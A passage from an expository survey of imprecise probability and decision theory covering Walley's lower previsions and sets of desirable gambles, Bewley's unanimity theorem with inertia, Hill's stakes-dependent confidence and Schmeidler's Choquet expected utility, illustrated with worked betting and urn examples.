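| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

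Every other function in the set is a weighted average of these three, so the expected value of *f* always lies between 1.3 and 5.8. The lower envelope theorem generalises this. Let *M* be the set of all probability functions that give every priced gamble an expected value of at least its buying price. The prices avoid sure loss exactly when *M* is not empty, and they are coherent exactly when

*L*(*f*) = min { *E*ₚ(*f*) : *p* in *M* } for every priced gamble *f*,

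where *E*ₚ(*f*) is the expected value of *f* under *p*. The natural extension to any other gamble is its lowest expected value over the same set. Coherent prices for all gambles therefore correspond one to one with closed, convex credal sets: sets that contain their own boundary and every weighted average of their members.

Lowest expected values must be coherent because the same probability function need not give the lowest value for both *f* and *g*, so the minimum for the sum is at least the sum of the minimums. The other direction uses the same kind of geometry as the proof of Wald's theorem. If the agent's commitments do not support buying a gamble at some price, a flat surface separates that transaction from all the transactions they do support, and the equation of the surface gives a probability function in *M* under which the price is too high.

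The theorem is about prices for gambles, and prices for tickets on events may carry less information. Walley's *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) illustrates this with another football match. The agent judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2 and of a loss between 0 and 1/3.

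The ranges alone also permit probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which make a draw more likely than a win. A gamble that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw therefore has a lower prevision of −1/6 given only the ranges, but 0 given the original judgements. This is why Walley could not start from probabilities of events and calculate expectations afterwards, as orthodox theorists do.

Adding weighted averages of its members to a credal set, by contrast, does not change the prices. The three corners of the triangle alone give the same lowest and highest expected value for every gamble as the whole triangle. Walley concludes that convexity has no practical significance as long as the credal set alone determines the agent's behaviour.

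### Sets of desirable gambles

A still simpler starting point is the set *D* of gambles that the agent would accept in preference to doing nothing. *Notes on desirability and conditional lower previsions* traces this approach to Smith and its main modern form to Williams. Walley's version has four axioms:

- A gamble that can lose and cannot win is not in *D*.
- A gamble that can win and cannot lose is in *D*.
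- If *f* is in *D*, so is *cf* for every *c* > 0.
- If *f* and *g* are in *D*, so is *f* + *g*.

The last two axioms depend on measuring payoffs in utility. Someone may gladly risk 10 euros on a bet and sensibly refuse to risk 100,000 on the same terms, but only because the larger sum matters to them more than 10,000 times as much. Given the four axioms, the lower prevision of *f* is the supremum of the prices μ for which *f* − μ is in *D*.

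The set also defines a preference order. The agent strictly prefers *f* to *g* if and only if *f* − *g* is in *D*, that is, if it would give up *g* to get *f*. Nobody strictly prefers an option to itself, so the gamble that always pays zero must be outside *D*, which de Cooman makes an axiom. Transitivity follows from the addition axiom, because *f* − *g* and *g* − *h* add up to *f* − *h*. Independence follows from the scaling axiom, because mixing *f* and *g* with the same third gamble only shrinks the difference between them. No axiom requires either *f* − *g* or *g* − *f* to be in *D*, so the order may be incomplete.

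In the first football example, the agent has no preference between *f* and a certain payment of 3. Exchanging 3 for *f* has a lower prevision of 1.3 − 3 = −1.7, and the reverse exchange has a lower prevision of 3 − 5.8 = −2.8, so the agent is committed to neither. The agent still has no preference if the payment rises to 3.1, so the two options are incomparable by the test of small improvements.

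Two gambles may be comparable even when their price ranges overlap. Let *g* pay 8 on a win, 5 on a draw and −6 on a loss. Its buying price is 0.4 and its selling price is 4.6, so its range overlaps with that of *f*, which runs from 1.3 to 5.8. But *f* − *g* pays 2, −1 and 1 in the three cases, and its lowest expected value is 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3. The agent therefore prefers *f*, because its expected value is higher than that of *g* under every probability function in the credal set. A higher buying price is not enough for preference. The agent would pay more for a certain 2 than for *f*, but does not prefer the certain 2, because the expected value of *f* may be as high as 5.8.

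#### What credal sets leave out

Different sets of desirable gambles can correspond to the same credal set, differing only over gambles whose lowest expected value is exactly zero. In Walley's example, someone tosses a fair coin, then may either toss it again or place it so that the second result matches or differs from the first. The agent gives heads probability 1/2 both times but knows nothing about how the results are connected. Its credal set ranges from a distribution under which the results always differ to one under which they always match.

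Suppose a gamble pays 2 on two heads, loses 1 on two tails and pays nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 0 if the results always differ and 1/2 if they always match. The credal set implies that the agent should accept the gamble with any added bonus, however small, but it doesn't determine whether the agent strictly prefers the gamble without a bonus to doing nothing. A set of desirable gambles does determine this, because it either includes the gamble or leaves it out.

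The answer can matter once the agent receives information. Suppose it learns that the results matched. The probability function on which they always differ gave this event probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot update it. If the agent's set *D* contains only the gambles that its credal set requires it to accept, its new probability for two heads can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose *D* also contains every gamble that pays nothing unless the results match and whose payoffs on two heads and two tails add up to more than zero. The new probability is then exactly 1/2.

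Walley grants that one could dismiss these differences as infinitely small in expected utility, but argues that they may stop being small after the agent observes an event to which it had given probability zero. With a continuous measurement, such as an exact temperature, every possible reading may have probability zero. A lower probability of zero is even more common, because it can simply mean that the agent has no evidence yet for the event.

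### Reasons for leaving a gap

Scarce evidence is the most familiar reason for setting a buying price below the selling price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes three tennis matches that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin invented in 1982. In match A, an observer knows that the players are about equally good. In match B, the observer has never heard of either player. In match C, the observer has heard that one player is much better, but not which one. A probability of 1/2 that the first server wins may seem natural in all three matches, but the observer has good grounds for trading near even odds only in match A. Walley's agent could set a buying price of 0.48 and a selling price of 0.52 for match A, and prices of 0.1 and 0.9 for match B.

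These prices do not capture every difference in the evidence. In match C, the observer thinks that the first server is either very likely or very unlikely to win. Adding the probabilities in between would not change the prices, so the observer may set the same two prices for matches B and C. Gärdenfors and Sahlin distinguished the two matches by giving each probability function a degree of reliability, which a credal set does not include.

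Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting. Zappia quotes Walley's view that when experts disagree, imprecision may reflect "unavoidable indeterminacy rather than incomplete modelling". Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a dam will fail at 0.1 and another at 0.4. An official who trusts both may have no reason to give their opinions equal weight, and neither engineer believes the average, 0.25. The philosopher Isaac Levi similarly held that refusing to name a probability can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify any particular number, rather than from confusion about one's own beliefs.

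Another reason is that a model need not describe everything the agent is disposed to do. Working out the exact price at which one would stop buying a ticket takes effort. Someone who would pay up to 0.34 can truthfully state a buying price of 0.3, since they are willing to pay that too, and they should accept every price that natural extension derives from it. Rounding a two-sided price is riskier, because a stated fair price of 0.3 commits the person to selling at 0.3 even if they would not sell for less than 0.36.

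This also answers Savage's complaint, in a 1962 letter to de Finetti, that upper and lower probabilities "at least double the vagueness" they are meant to reduce. The agent would have to find two exact numbers instead of one if its prices had to mark the precise limits of its willingness to trade, but it can choose safe round numbers if they record only some of its commitments. Part of the gap between the prices may then reflect trades the agent would make but has not mentioned.

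### What the gap measures

De Cooman interprets a lower probability both as a betting rate and as a measure of the evidence in favour of an event. One objection is that the betting rate has no fixed meaning as a degree of belief, because people leave gaps between their prices for many reasons. De Finetti and Savage raised an early form of this objection in 1962, in a discussion of Smith's work that they added to a paper on choosing initial probabilities. They conceded that people have such gaps, but attributed them to incomplete knowledge of one's own opinions. Similarly, someone who knows only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle can give only a range for its area, even though the area has an exact value.

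The comparison assumes that the agent has an exact probability to discover. Vicig and Seidenfeld reply with Levi's distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probabilities. Only an agent with an imprecise probability is committed to settling on one number eventually. If the agent's probability is imprecise in this sense, the common choices in Ellsberg's urn are still a mistake, because no single probability for blue supports both.

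Savage was less sure in private than in print. In a 1961 letter, he admitted that he could state a probability for total war in the near future only "with ample uncertainty". He and de Finetti quoted the letter in their Italian paper, where they also compared a person in doubt to a group whose members hold different opinions. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, in *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning*, take such passages to show that the two men sometimes gave intervals of initial probabilities a role in how people ought to reason, as well as in describing how they do.

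De Finetti and Savage also tried to show that the gap costs money. A seller offers 100 tickets that each pay 100 euros if an event *A* happens, at prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros. The seller offers another 100 tickets at the same prices that pay if *A* does not happen. A buyer with a probability of 0.63 for *A* buys the 63 cheapest tickets on *A* and the 37 cheapest against it. A buyer with lower and upper probabilities of 0.53 and 0.73 supposedly buys only 53 and 27:

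| Buyer | Total cost | Gain if *A* happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability, 0.63 | 2,719 | 3,581 | 981 |
| Range from 0.53 to 0.73 | 1,809 | 3,491 | 891 |

The second buyer does worse by 90 euros in either case. Vicig and Seidenfeld answer that this buyer has misapplied Smith's theory by judging each ticket on its own. The 20 tickets the buyer leaves behind, ten on each side, cost 910 euros in total and are certain to pay 1,000. Because the combination can win and cannot lose, the second axiom for desirable gambles requires the agent to accept it. This reply works because the seller offers all the tickets at once, whereas the two rain tickets in the earlier example were not offered together.

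The broader objection remains, because a gap between buying and selling prices can appear even when an agent has an exact probability. Someone who gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 but dislikes financial risk might pay at most 450 euros for a ticket worth 1,000 on heads, and demand at least 550 to sell one. Measuring the payoffs in utility removes this cause but not strategic caution, such as a trader's fear that anyone eager to take the other side of a bet knows something the trader doesn't. The online post *Imprecise Probability I* treats the gap as a measure of how adversarial the situation is.

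A more serious problem for a theory of incomplete preferences is that the two prices alone do not show whether an agent's preferences are complete. Schmeidler's agent has complete preferences but can have the same two prices as Walley's. It may strictly prefer not betting to either trade, in which case it would pay a small fee to avoid either one. Walley's agent may refuse the same trades without preferring not to bet, so it is not committed to paying the fee.

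The buying price is a commitment to trade, and the theorems about coherence and natural extension require no other interpretation. The meaning of the gap between the buying and selling prices depends on further assumptions. It shows that the agent's preferences are incomplete only if the prices are in units of utility, the agent is not guarding against a better-informed opponent, and its stated commitments include all its preferences. An agent with complete preferences could still have a gap in Walley's model if it left some of them unstated.

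## Bewley: preference by unanimity, with inertia

Walley's agent may either trade or refuse at any price between its buying and selling prices. Bewley assumed that the agent refuses, and used this assumption to explain why people who disagree about the future rarely bet with each other.

### Disagreement without betting

Suppose two business owners with the same costs, information and aims each plan a factory. A factory of size *n* costs *n*²/20 to build, and earns *n* if demand is high and nothing if demand is low, all in units of utility. An owner who gives high demand the probability *p* does best with a factory of size 10*p*. If one owner builds a factory of size 3 and the other a factory of size 5, expected utility theory implies that their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. They should then be eager to bet with each other, because if the second owner buys from the first, for 0.40, a ticket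 that pays 1 if demand is high, each expects to gain 0.10.

Bewley doubts that people behave like this. People often disagree over joint decisions, but few bet outside casinos and race tracks. One explanation is that each side suspects the other has secret information. Bewley finds this hard to reconcile with how fond people usually are of their own decisions.

Bewley's own explanation draws on Knight, who thought that uncertainty was very common in economic life and that the function of entrepreneurs was to make investments with uncertain outcomes. An expected utility maximiser does not distinguish between risk and uncertainty, and treats a personal probability of 0.3 exactly like a 30% chance on a roulette wheel. Bewley's agent instead has a credal set, which is wider when there is more uncertainty, and makes a new investment only if the expected gain is positive under every probability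 function in the set. Bewley admits that Knight's ideas were somewhat vague and that attaching Knight's name to this theory may be unfair, since maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility, also expresses an aversion to uncertainty.

### The unanimity theorem

Bewley's first theorem concerns gambles over a finite set of states. It makes six assumptions about strict preference:

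- Once the agent learns that an event has happened, its preferences depend only on the payoffs within that event.
- The agent prefers a gamble that pays at least as much in every state and more in some state.
- Preference is transitive, and the agent prefers no gamble to itself.
- If the agent prefers *y* to *x*, it also prefers to *x* every gamble that is close enough to *y*.
- Preferences satisfy independence.
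- If everyone agrees that an event has probability *q*, the agent treats a ticket that pays 1 on the event like a certain payment of *q*.

Given these assumptions, there is a closed, convex credal set *M* such that

*x* ≻ *y* if and only if *E*ₚ(*x*) > *E*ₚ(*y*) for every *p* in *M*.

After learning that an event has happened, the agent applies the same rule with probabilities conditional on that event. Every member of *M* assigns the agreed probabilities to events with known odds and a positive probability to every state. The preferences are complete exactly when *M* has a single member.

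The proof uses the set *K* of gambles that the agent prefers to zero, the gamble that pays nothing in any state. Suppose the agent prefers *y* to *z*. Mixing each half and half with −*z* gives ½(*y* − *z*) and zero, so by independence the agent prefers ½(*y* − *z*) to zero. Mixing a gamble with zero only changes its scale, so the agent also prefers *y* − *z* to zero. These steps also work in reverse, so the agent prefers *y* to *z* exactly when *y* − *z* is in *K*. The set *K* therefore determines all the agent's preferences.

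Independence and transitivity make *K* a convex cone, which means it contains all positive multiples and weighted averages of its members. The fourth assumption makes *K* open, so it does not include its boundary. As in the proof of the lower envelope theorem, a flat surface can then separate *K* from any gamble outside it. The equation of the surface gives a probability function under which every gamble in *K* has a positive expected value and the gamble outside does not. This function gives every state a positive probability because *K* contains a ticket on each state. *M* is the set of all probability functions that give every gamble in *K* a positive expected value.

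A second theorem also derives the utility function, from preferences between acts that yield lotteries over prizes. It further assumes that preferences are state-independent and are complete once the agent knows the state, and that the agent prefers some prize to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory then holds for known odds, and preferences are incomplete only when the acts depend on events of unknown probability.

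*K* is a set of desirable gambles in Walley's sense, except that it must be open. Because it is open, every distribution in the agent's credal set gives every possible event a positive probability, which avoids Walley's problem of updating on events that some of the distributions give probability zero. But the agent also cannot be quite as ignorant as Walley allows. In Ellsberg's urn, the lower probability of blue can be as close to zero as one likes, but not exactly zero.

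Bewley credits these theorems to Aumann, Smith and Walley, but considers his emphasis on inertia new. In his view, the statisticians assumed that nobody accepts a gamble without preferring it to zero, and they neither stated nor defended this assumption.

### One ticket and two agents

Suppose the probability of high demand runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in an agent's credal set. The agent can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if demand is high:

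| Price | Expected gain from buying | Expected gain from selling | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.35 to −0.05 | buys |
| 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 | −0.30 to 0 | nothing |
| 0.45 | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.15 | nothing |
| 0.60 | −0.30 to 0 | 0 to 0.30 | nothing |
| 0.65 | −0.35 to −0.05 | 0.05 to 0.35 | sells |

At any price from 0.30 to 0.60, the agent prefers neither trade to doing nothing, so by inertia it does nothing. It judges each bet by the lowest probability of winning, so it will risk 1 on high demand only if it stands to win more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and 1 on low demand only if it stands to win more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

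Suppose a second agent's probabilities for high demand run from 0.5 to 0.8. It buys only below 0.5, and the first agent sells only above 0.6, so they cannot agree on a price. Trade in the other direction fails too, because the second agent sells only above 0.8 and the first buys only below 0.3. If the second agent's range were instead 0.7 to 0.9, it would buy from the first at any price between 0.6 and 0.7. In general, two such agents bet on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is higher than the highest probability the other gives it.

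With more than two states, the agents can find a bet that both will accept exactly when their credal sets share no probability function. If the sets do share one, any bet with a positive expected value for one agent under that function has a negative expected value for the other. If they share none, a hyperplane separates the two sets, and its equation describes a bet that both agents prefer to doing nothing.

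The two factory owners may therefore have exactly the same beliefs. If both have the range from 0.3 to 0.6, neither prefers any other size to a factory of size 3 or to one of size 5, and both prefer either size to building nothing. But neither prefers to trade the ticket at 0.40, because the expected gain from buying it ranges from −0.10 to 0.20.

Preferences alone do not explain why the owners refrain from betting. Neither prefers refusing the ticket to trading it, so both could trade it at 0.40 without acting against any preference. Inertia rules out this trade. Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", not a consequence of rationality, and grants that choosing a plan the agent cannot compare with its initial position would be equally rational.

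### Three versions of inertia

To apply the inertia assumption, one must specify the status quo. This is difficult in standard decision theory, where an agent chooses one plan for its whole life at the outset. Bewley offers three versions of the assumption, and with each he also requires that the agent never adopt a plan when it prefers another available one.

In the first version, a new option surprises the agent, who had either never thought of it or given it probability zero. The status quo is the agent's existing plan, which it changes only for one it prefers in the new situation. Bewley argues that a rational agent can give probability zero to something that then happens, because a false assumption is irrational only if the agent had good reason to doubt it. He adds that this kind of inertia prevents the agent from accepting a cycle of surprise offers and losing a little money each time.

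In the second version, the agent knows in advance that new options may appear in each period, and it can always leave them alone. Its plan has the inertia property if, in every situation that could arise, it uses the new options only when it then prefers doing so to leaving them alone. Such a plan may be a bad one, as it is for the earlier agent that could buy a ticket on rain and later a ticket on no rain, for 0.45 each. This agent prefers neither purchase to refusing, so a plan with inertia must refuse both. But if it knows that both offers are coming, it prefers a plan to buy both, for a sure profit, to refusing both.

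Bewley's Theorem 3 gives conditions under which this conflict does not arise. The total payoff must be the sum of the payoffs from each period's options, and no option may affect the payoffs from another period's options. The agent must also be able to treat the uncertainties about different periods' options as unrelated. More exactly, whichever of the agent's possible probability functions we pick for each period's options, the agent's credal set must contain a joint probability function that combines them as independent. Given these conditions and a more technical one, some plan has the inertia property and no other plan is preferred to it. The two rain tickets violate the conditions because both depend on the same weather.

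Bewley proves the theorem by constructing such a plan. The agent leaves each period's options alone unless it prefers some way of using them. If it does, it picks a way that it prefers to leaving them alone and that no other way improves on. Each part of the plan is then optimal under some probability function. The independence condition lets Bewley combine these functions into a single member of the credal set under which the whole plan is optimal, so the agent can't prefer any other plan.

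The third version applies to people who cannot plan for everything. When they have no plan for a new option, they use it only if it looks like an improvement when they become aware of it. Bewley tests whether this is rational with an example in which someone neglects an unlikely offer.

In this example, a person gets utility log(1 + *x*) from spending *x*, both now and in the final period. Their income arrives in the final period and is 3 if times are bad and 5 if times are good. The probability of bad times lies between 1/6 and 1/3. They can borrow now without interest. Later, with a small probability α, an insurer will offer two units of money in bad times for each unit they give up in good times.

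A person who ignores this possibility may borrow 2, the best amount if bad times have probability 1/3. They will have 1 left in bad times and 3 in good times. If the insurer then appears, buying a little cover raises their expected utility at a probability of 1/3 but lowers it at 1/6. They do not prefer to buy, so they refuse.

Suppose they had instead planned to borrow slightly more and to buy an equal amount of cover if the insurer appeared. Per unit of extra borrowing, their expected utility would rise by α/12 if the probability of bad times is 1/3, and by α/48 + (1 − α)/24 if it is 1/6. It would also rise for every probability in between, so they should prefer this plan however small α is. Bewley concludes that ignoring the insurer was not rational.

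Bewley then defends the third version by arguing that nobody can plan a whole life in advance. Faster computers would not help, because people lack the imagination to foresee every possibility. A sensible person might therefore follow a rough plan and change it only for an improvement, which saves effort and avoids constant revision. But he concedes that rationality becomes ambiguous once people cannot plan completely, so the version he recommends for applications is also the one with the weakest claim to describe rational behaviour.

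### Objections to the theory

Bewley himself raises the objection that one cannot predict decisions from preferences. If both factory owners have the range from 0.3 to 0.6, the theory allows each to build any size from 3 up to just under 6 and gives no reason to choose one over another. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) attributes this to the requirement that every probability function agree, which leaves many pairs of options unranked, and proposes a rule that ranks more pairs. Bewley suspected that the indeterminacy is real, in which case a theory that removed it would be mistaken.

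The same credal set can also represent complete preferences. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a rule that Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied in 2011: *f* is at least as good as *g* if at least one probability function in the set gives *f* at least as high an expected utility. By this rule, the agent in the table is indifferent between doing nothing and buying the ticket at either 0.44 or 0.45, although it strictly prefers buying at 0.44 to buying at 0.45. The preferences are complete but not transitive, and they still do not determine whether the agent buys.

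*Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) proposes two measures to separate incomparability from a definite dislike of betting. The first is how much sure money must be added to a gamble before the agent finds it at least as good as the alternative. The second is how much must be taken away before the agent finds the alternative at least as good. Bewley's agent needs a bonus of 0.15 before it finds buying the ticket at 0.45 as good as doing nothing, and a penalty of 0.15 before it finds doing nothing as good as buying. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility with the same credal set has the same buying and selling prices and also needs the bonus of 0.15, but it needs no penalty because it already prefers doing nothing.

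Another difficulty is that the theory's predictions depend on the status quo, which may be unclear. At a price of 0.45, an agent that already owns the ticket keeps it, and an otherwise identical agent without one does not buy it. If an insurance policy renews automatically unless the customer cancels it, the status quo could be either being insured or being uninsured, so anyone applying the theory needs a reason for choosing one. Chambers and Melkonyan (2020), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, observe that earlier work took the status quo as given, and they develop a way to derive it within the model.

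They also show that the result about betting depends on what else the agents can change. If agents can choose from a convex set of plans, so that they can always move part of the way from one plan to another, betting becomes likely even between agents with identical tastes and opportunities. The factory owners illustrate this. Suppose that they have not yet built their factories and can revise their plans to a size of 4 each, while the owner who had planned the smaller factory sells the other a ticket on high demand for 0.40:

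| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| First owner: size 3 to size 4 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| First owner: sells the ticket | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| First owner: total change | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second owner: size 5 to size 4 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second owner: buys the ticket | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Second owner: total change | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both owners gain 0.05 whatever happens, so inertia does not stop them. Bewley's explanation for the lack of betting works once the factories are built and cannot change size, but it is much weaker for people who can still adjust what they are doing.

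Another objection concerns independence, the axiom that Bewley keeps. Chambers and colleagues point out that the usual arguments for it, such as Savage's sure-thing principle, rely on the agent judging an act by ranking many hypothetical compound lotteries, which is reasonable only if the agent can compare any two options. Someone who drops completeness because some comparisons are too hard can hardly assume that these harder ones are always possible. Chambers and colleagues think that transitivity becomes more attractive without completeness, because it no longer has to apply to rankings that the agent was forced to make.

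Independence matters less to Bewley's economic conclusions than to his theorem. He notes that the conclusions require only preferences that are transitive and favor more over less, and a credal set such that the agent prefers *x* to *y* only if *x* has the higher expected utility under every member. The agent need not prefer *x* whenever this condition holds. Two agents whose credal sets share a probability function will still refuse to bet with each other, even if their preferences violate independence.

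Weakening independence alone may be hard, however. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a wider family of preferences, in which a probability function can count to a greater or lesser degree instead of being either in or out of the credal set. Preferences in this family satisfy independence exactly when they are transitive, and those that satisfy both are Bewley's.

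### Markets with inertia

Bewley says that "exasperation and defeat" in trying to explain rigid wages led him to the theory. His explanation, which he presents as speculation, assumes that a firm's owners and employees have the same information and agree on what counts as a fair division of the firm's earnings. If the firm's prospects are uncertain enough, they may still be unable to tell which wage is fair, and each side can exaggerate its opinion. This makes bargaining costly, so both sides have reason to sign long, simple contracts and to adjust the old wage by a formula. Bewley similarly suggests that inertia could explain missing insurance markets and poorly diversified portfolios.

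Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, built a general equilibrium model of traders with Bewley's preferences. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, extended it to many periods. An equilibrium in their model is a set of prices and a division of goods such that supply matches demand and no trader can afford a plan they prefer to their own. Choosing one probability function from each trader's credal set turns the market into an ordinary one, whose equilibria are all equilibria of the original market too. The original market usually has infinitely many equilibria, and some leave traders with plans they cannot compare with their endowments. Dana and Riedel therefore add inertia by requiring that anyone who trades prefers the result to their endowment.

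They then consider two traders, one of whom gains exactly what the other loses. Part of each trader's income depends on a risk with known odds. The rest depends on an uncertain quantity whose average change per period could be anything from −κ to κ, so κ measures the amount of ambiguity. If both traders had the same single probability function, they would insure each other against all risk.

The result with incomplete preferences depends on κ. In the first period, the risky and uncertain parts of a trader's income each have a variance of 1. Under the model's utility function, a normally distributed income is worth its mean minus half its variance. If the uncertain part has mean *m*, the trader's original income is worth *m* − 1, the income without the risky part is worth *m* − ½, and full insurance is worth 0. Removing the risky part is an improvement for every *m*, so the traders always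 insure against it. Full insurance is at least as good as the original income for every *m* up to κ only if κ is at most 1. Above that threshold, each trader's credal set contains a probability function that gives the trader's uncertain income a mean above 1, so the trader does not prefer full insurance to keeping the original income.

For κ of 1 or more, Dana and Riedel find an equilibrium in which the traders still exchange all their risk but do not trade insurance against uncertainty. This supports Bewley's suggestion about missing insurance markets and makes it more precise, because trade stops only where the odds are unknown. Inertia rules out many equilibria but does not give a definite prediction, because infinitely many other equilibria with inertia lie close to this one, and the same is true of the full-insurance equilibrium when κ is below 1.

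### Confidence and stakes

Bewley's credal set is the same whether an agent is betting a dollar or its life savings. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, argues that this is a mistake. Imagine an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. Fifteen draws with replacement have produced nine black balls. A small bet on offer has a positive expected value if more than 40% of the balls are black. A standard statistical test rejects a proportion of 40% at the 10% significance level, which may be enough evidence for a small bet. If the stakes are 100,000 times as large, a reasonable person may want stronger evidence and have no preference between betting and not betting. Independence forbids preferring the small bet to not betting while having no preference about the large one, because the small bet is a mixture of the large one with not betting.

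Hill separates two requirements of the independence axiom. If an agent prefers one option to another and both are mixed with a third, the agent must still have a preference between the mixtures, and that preference must go in the same direction. Hill keeps only the second requirement and weakens transitivity in a similar way. The agent may lack a preference where the standard axioms require one, but its preferences never form a cycle.

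The agent has a nested family of credal sets instead of a single one. It is more confident in a probability judgement that holds throughout a larger set. The stakes of a choice determine which set the agent uses, and it prefers one option to another if the first has higher expected utility under every probability function in that set. For the small bet on the urn, the agent might use a set in which the probability of black runs from 0.5 to 0.7, and accept the bet. For the large bet, it might use a set in which that probability runs from 0.3 to 0.85, and have no preference.

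Hill proves that preferences satisfy his axioms exactly when such a model represents them, and that the preferences determine the family of sets uniquely. The most distinctive axiom is that an agent that can compare two options at some level of stakes can still compare them when less is at stake. If preferences are also complete, the model reduces to expected utility. But Hill leaves open how to measure the stakes, for instance by the worst possible payoff or by the largest difference between the payoffs. Until someone chooses a measure, the model makes no definite predictions about where incomparability begins.

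The model also distinguishes two ways of choosing when the agent cannot stay with the status quo. A governor deciding on a nuclear plant might rely only on beliefs that deserve enough confidence given the stakes. An entrepreneur might follow a hunch, which in the model means using the smallest credal set in the family. If that set has a single member, an agent who follows hunches behaves like an expected utility maximiser when forced to choose.

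Relying only on sufficiently confident beliefs can lead to cycles in forced choices, even though the underlying preferences have none. In Hill's two-state example, an agent compares options by their lowest expected value. The agent gives the first state a probability of exactly 0.6 if no payoff is negative, but uses the range from 0.4 to 0.8 if an option could lose 2,000. Option A pays 500 for certain, B pays 4,100 in the first state and loses 2,000 in the second, and C pays 1,000 in the first state and nothing in the second. The agent therefore chooses C over A, A over B, and B over C.

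| Options | Probability of the first state | Lowest expected values | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.4 to 0.8 | 500 and 440 | A |
| B or C | 0.4 to 0.8 | 440 and 400 | B |
| A or C | 0.6 | 500 and 600 | C |

The cycle arises because the agent evaluates C with one credal set when the alternative is B and with another when the alternative is A. Hill shows that the agent can avoid such cycles only by assigning stakes to each option separately, so that it always evaluates a given option with the same set.

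Trade is also harder in Hill's model than in Bewley's. When traders have Bewley's preferences and everyone could do better, there is a single round of trades that all those involved would accept and that leaves nobody able to do better without making others worse off. With stakes-dependent confidence, a trader may accept a small exchange but refuse a large one in the same direction. Reaching such an outcome may take several rounds, and sometimes no finite number is enough. Hill suggests that this could explain why the public resists large reforms that most economists favour, and why markets might take longer to settle after a crash has shaken investors' confidence, though he knew of no study that had tested the prediction about markets.

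## Schmeidler: expected utility with non-additive probability

Bewley's theory permits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn but cannot explain them by preference alone. Schmeidler explains them by letting an agent's probability for "blue or yellow" exceed the sum of its probabilities for blue and for yellow. The agent can still compare any two acts, because it uses these non-additive probabilities to compute an expected utility for each act and prefers the act with the higher one.

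### Capacities

A capacity *v* gives every event a number from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and no event gets a lower number than an event it contains. A probability function is a capacity that is additive, meaning that *v*(*A* or *B*) = *v*(*A*) + *v*(*B*) whenever *A* and *B* cannot both happen.

Suppose a very cautious agent faces the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Its capacity for each event is the smallest share of the balls that could have the winning colours:

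| Event | Red | Blue | Yellow | Blue or yellow | Red or blue | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A bet that pays 1 on an event and nothing otherwise is worth the capacity of that event. The bet on red (I) is therefore worth 1/3, the bet on blue (II) 0, the bet on red or yellow (III) 1/3, and the bet on blue or yellow (IV) 2/3. The agent strictly prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects commonly did.

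Blue has capacity 0, but adding it to the winning colours of a bet on yellow raises the bet's value from 0 to 2/3, so the agent does not regard blue as impossible. The capacity of an event measures how much the agent will stake on it, which depends both on the agent's beliefs and on how much the agent dislikes unknown odds.

### The Choquet integral

An act with several different payoffs needs a further rule. The obvious rule, multiplying each payoff by the capacity of the event that yields it and adding up the results, can rank a better act below a worse one, as Gilboa (1987) warns in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*. Under this rule, an act that pays 1 on every colour is worth 1, but an act that pays 1 on red, 1.01 on blue and 1.02 on yellow is worth only 1/3, even though it pays at least as much in every state.

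The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, avoids the problem. It starts from the lowest payoff, which the agent is sure to get, and multiplies each further step up by the capacity of the event that the act pays at least that much. If the payoffs in states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ ≤ … ≤ *x*ₙ, the value of the act is

*C*(*f*) = *x*₁ + Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁) · *v*({*s*ᵢ, …, *s*ₙ}), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*.

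Take an act that pays 30 on red, 60 on blue and 0 on yellow, in units of utility:

| Part of the payoff | Colours that yield it | Capacity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest payoff, 0 | all | 1 | 0 |
| The step from 0 to 30 | red or blue | 1/3 | 10 |
| The step from 30 to 60 | blue | 0 | 0 |

The act is worth 10. By the same method, the act that pays 1, 1.01 and 1.02 is worth 1 + 0.01 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 0, or about 1.007, so it now ranks above a sure payoff of 1.

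The integral is also a weighted average of the payoffs. The weight of a state is the amount by which it raises the capacity when we add it to the states that pay more. In the example, blue has weight 0, red has weight 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 and yellow has weight 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The weights always add up to 1, but they depend on the order of the payoffs. If yellow paid 60 and blue paid 0, blue would have the weight of 2/3. For this capacity, red always has weight 1/3, and the rest goes to whichever of the other two colours pays less:

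*C*(*f*) = 1/3 · *f*(red) + 2/3 · min{*f*(blue), *f*(yellow)}.

### Comonotonic independence

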